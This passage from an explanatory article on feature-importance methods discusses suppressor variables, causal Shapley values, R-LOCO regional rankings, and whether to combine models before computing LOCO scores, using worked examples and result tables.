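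Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. The high scores correctly measure x2's importance for prediction, since a model without x2 could explain only 20% of the signal's variance, but they are not evidence that x2 reflects the signal.

In another example from the same paper, the best linear classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the informative channel, 0.04 for the uninformative one, and 0.92 for the classifier's output. The factor of two depends partly on units. The uninformative channel varies much less, and standardising both channels reduces its weight to a little over 40% of the informative channel's, which is still far from the zero that its lack of association with the class would suggest.

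Suppressors also occur outside brain recordings. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. The paper proposes that a score should be nonzero only for features statistically associated with the outcome, and lists permutation importance, LIME, gradients and SHAP among the methods that fail this test. The list draws partly on *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), which derives formulas for the scores that popular methods give in a two-feature problem.

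This matters for audits of discrimination, because an importance score cannot show whether a hiring model uses a protected attribute, such as sex, to predict job performance or to remove the attribute's influence from another feature. The heartbeat model does the second, and its output is statistically independent of x2 because x2 has a nonzero weight.

The 2013 paper's remedy for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to local explanations of nonlinear models and tests it on synthetic images and on brain scans with artificial lesions.

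Looking at one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination, as Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley*. Suppose the outcome is x1·x2, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal chance. Neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. A rule that credits features only for individual association would score both at zero. In the small network, x1 also has no covariance with the output.

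Martin and Haufe argue that separating useful combinations from suppressors requires causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes raises the reading by 40, each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Their formula gives a patient with a reading of 125 a 66% chance of diabetes after 35 grams of carbohydrate, but less than 0.1% after 85 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, although a single breakfast neither prevents nor indicates the disease.

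The modified Shapley value measures what a feature would reveal if someone had set the other features by intervention instead of observing them. It gives carbohydrates no importance in this example. But computing it requires knowing the causal relationships between the variables, which scientists often hope to learn from the ranking.

Researchers often use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data instead. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% did this. In simulations where the true relationship was linear, the explanations often got even the direction of a feature's effect wrong, and they became less accurate as the number of features grew.

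### Measuring importance region by region

A single global ranking can hide the fact that a model uses different features for different inputs. Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), which produces a separate ranking for each group of inputs. It has four steps:

1. Train a model with all the features, and one without each feature.
2. For each row of data, record how much the loss rises when each feature is missing.
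3. Group the rows whose lists of increases are similar.
4. Average the increases within each group, and assign a new input to the group whose members are closest to it.

They tested it on three models in which switches determine which features matter. The first is the linear switching model from earlier sections. The second adds squares and square roots, and the third has two switches and uses products of features. The table shows how many of the features in use at an input were among the highest-scoring, ignoring the switches.

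| Method | Linear | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Ordinary LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO is clearly better on all three. Amoukou and Brunel also tested it on two real datasets by setting the features it ranked highest to zero and measuring how much the model's performance fell. R-LOCO beat every alternative on the Diabetes dataset. On California Housing, it was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that.

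The gap between the first two rows of the table shows that the grouping step causes most of the errors. If a group contains rows from another region, its scores mix those of the two regions in proportion to the number of misplaced rows. The grouping step cannot separate some regions. For a model that outputs x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when it is negative, the squared-error increases are x2² for both features on both sides, so they don't distinguish the two regions. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to each list, which solves this case.

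Their guarantee that scores depend only on the active region also assumes that regions are rectangular, and the proof covers only features that do not help define the boundaries. ReLU networks usually have sloping boundaries that depend on many features. In the small network, both features define every boundary. If we group its inputs perfectly by triangle, the average increases in squared error are as follows.

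| Triangle | Slopes for x1 and x2 | Regional importance of x1 | Regional importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 and 2 | 1/24 | 1/6 |
| Top | 1 and 1 | 1/24 | 1/6 |
| Bottom | −1 and 1 | 1/24 | 1/6 |
| Left | 0 and 0 | 1/24 | 0 |

In the left triangle the output is always 0, yet x1 has a positive score because the best prediction without x1 is x2 − 1/2, which is usually wrong there. The scores correctly measure how much worse predictions for these inputs would be without a feature, but they don't describe the formula inside the region. The averages for the other three triangles are identical, although their slopes differ.

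### Combine the models, or average their scores?

Training the same kind of model twice can give two different importance rankings, even if both models predict equally well. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo et al., 2026) shows that for LOCO and SAGE, it is usually better to average the predictions of several models and then measure feature importance in the combined model than to average the models' importance scores, as is common.

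A trained model's excess risk is the amount by which its error exceeds the best possible error. The LOCO estimate is off by the excess risk of the model without the feature minus that of the full model, plus sampling noise. If these excess risks are 0.3 and 0.1, each estimate is too high by about 0.2, and so is the average of ten such estimates. Averaging the predictions of ten models instead cancels part of their individual errors, so both excess risks fall.

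For squared error, Paillard and colleagues give the reduction as

error after combining models = error after averaging scores × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 0.28, so the error of 0.2 falls to about 0.06. If the models all make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and combining them achieves nothing. The formula also leaves out any systematic error that affects the full and reduced models differently, because combining models cannot remove it.

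The comparison of the two approaches used neural networks and random forests on three standard test functions with 20 features. Combining the models before computing LOCO scores brought the scores closer to the true values and made them better at separating relevant features from irrelevant ones. The order made little difference for permutation importance, because it uses the same model on both sides of the comparison, so the model's excess risk cancels.

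The real-world test used blood samples from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict body mass index from 50 proteins preselected from 2,922. A combination of ten models had an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the individual models. Both approaches found well-known markers such as leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce. Only the combined model gave clear importance to two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, which earlier research had linked to insulin and body fat. This is weaker evidence than the results from the test functions, because nobody knows the true ranking for these data.

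These results are about estimating how useful a feature is for predicting the outcome. A regulator who wants to know what a particular lending model relies on should measure feature importance in that model, since a combination of ten others may rely on different features.

### What the lack of a ground truth excuses

People can defend a questionable ranking by pointing out that importance has no correct definition. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Hama, Mase and Owen, who write that "there is no ground truth for variable importance". Permutation importance and LOCO can therefore rank x1 and x3 in opposite orders without either being wrong, and no benchmark can show that one of the four methods is best for every purpose.

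But once someone has chosen a question, it has a right answer, and a method can give a wrong one. For the small network, retraining without x1 raises the smallest achievable error by exactly 1/24, so an estimate of zero would be wrong. The lack of a single definition of importance also doesn't justify answering one question and reporting the result as the answer to another. For example, a score for how much a model relies on a protein should not be reported as a finding about what causes obesity.

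One could define importance as the mean absolute slope, which would make an average of exact slopes correct by definition. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues criticise this kind of circularity, in which the algorithm defines the problem it solves. For the earlier example x1 + 0.1·sin(50·x2), with both features uniform between 0 and 2π, this definition makes x2 about three times as important as x1, although x2 accounts for only about 0.2% of the output's variance. That ranking makes sense only for decisions where steepness matters more than the size of the effect, such as when tiny measurement errors in a feature are the main concern. People who ask which inputs matter most to a model usually don't have such decisions in mind.
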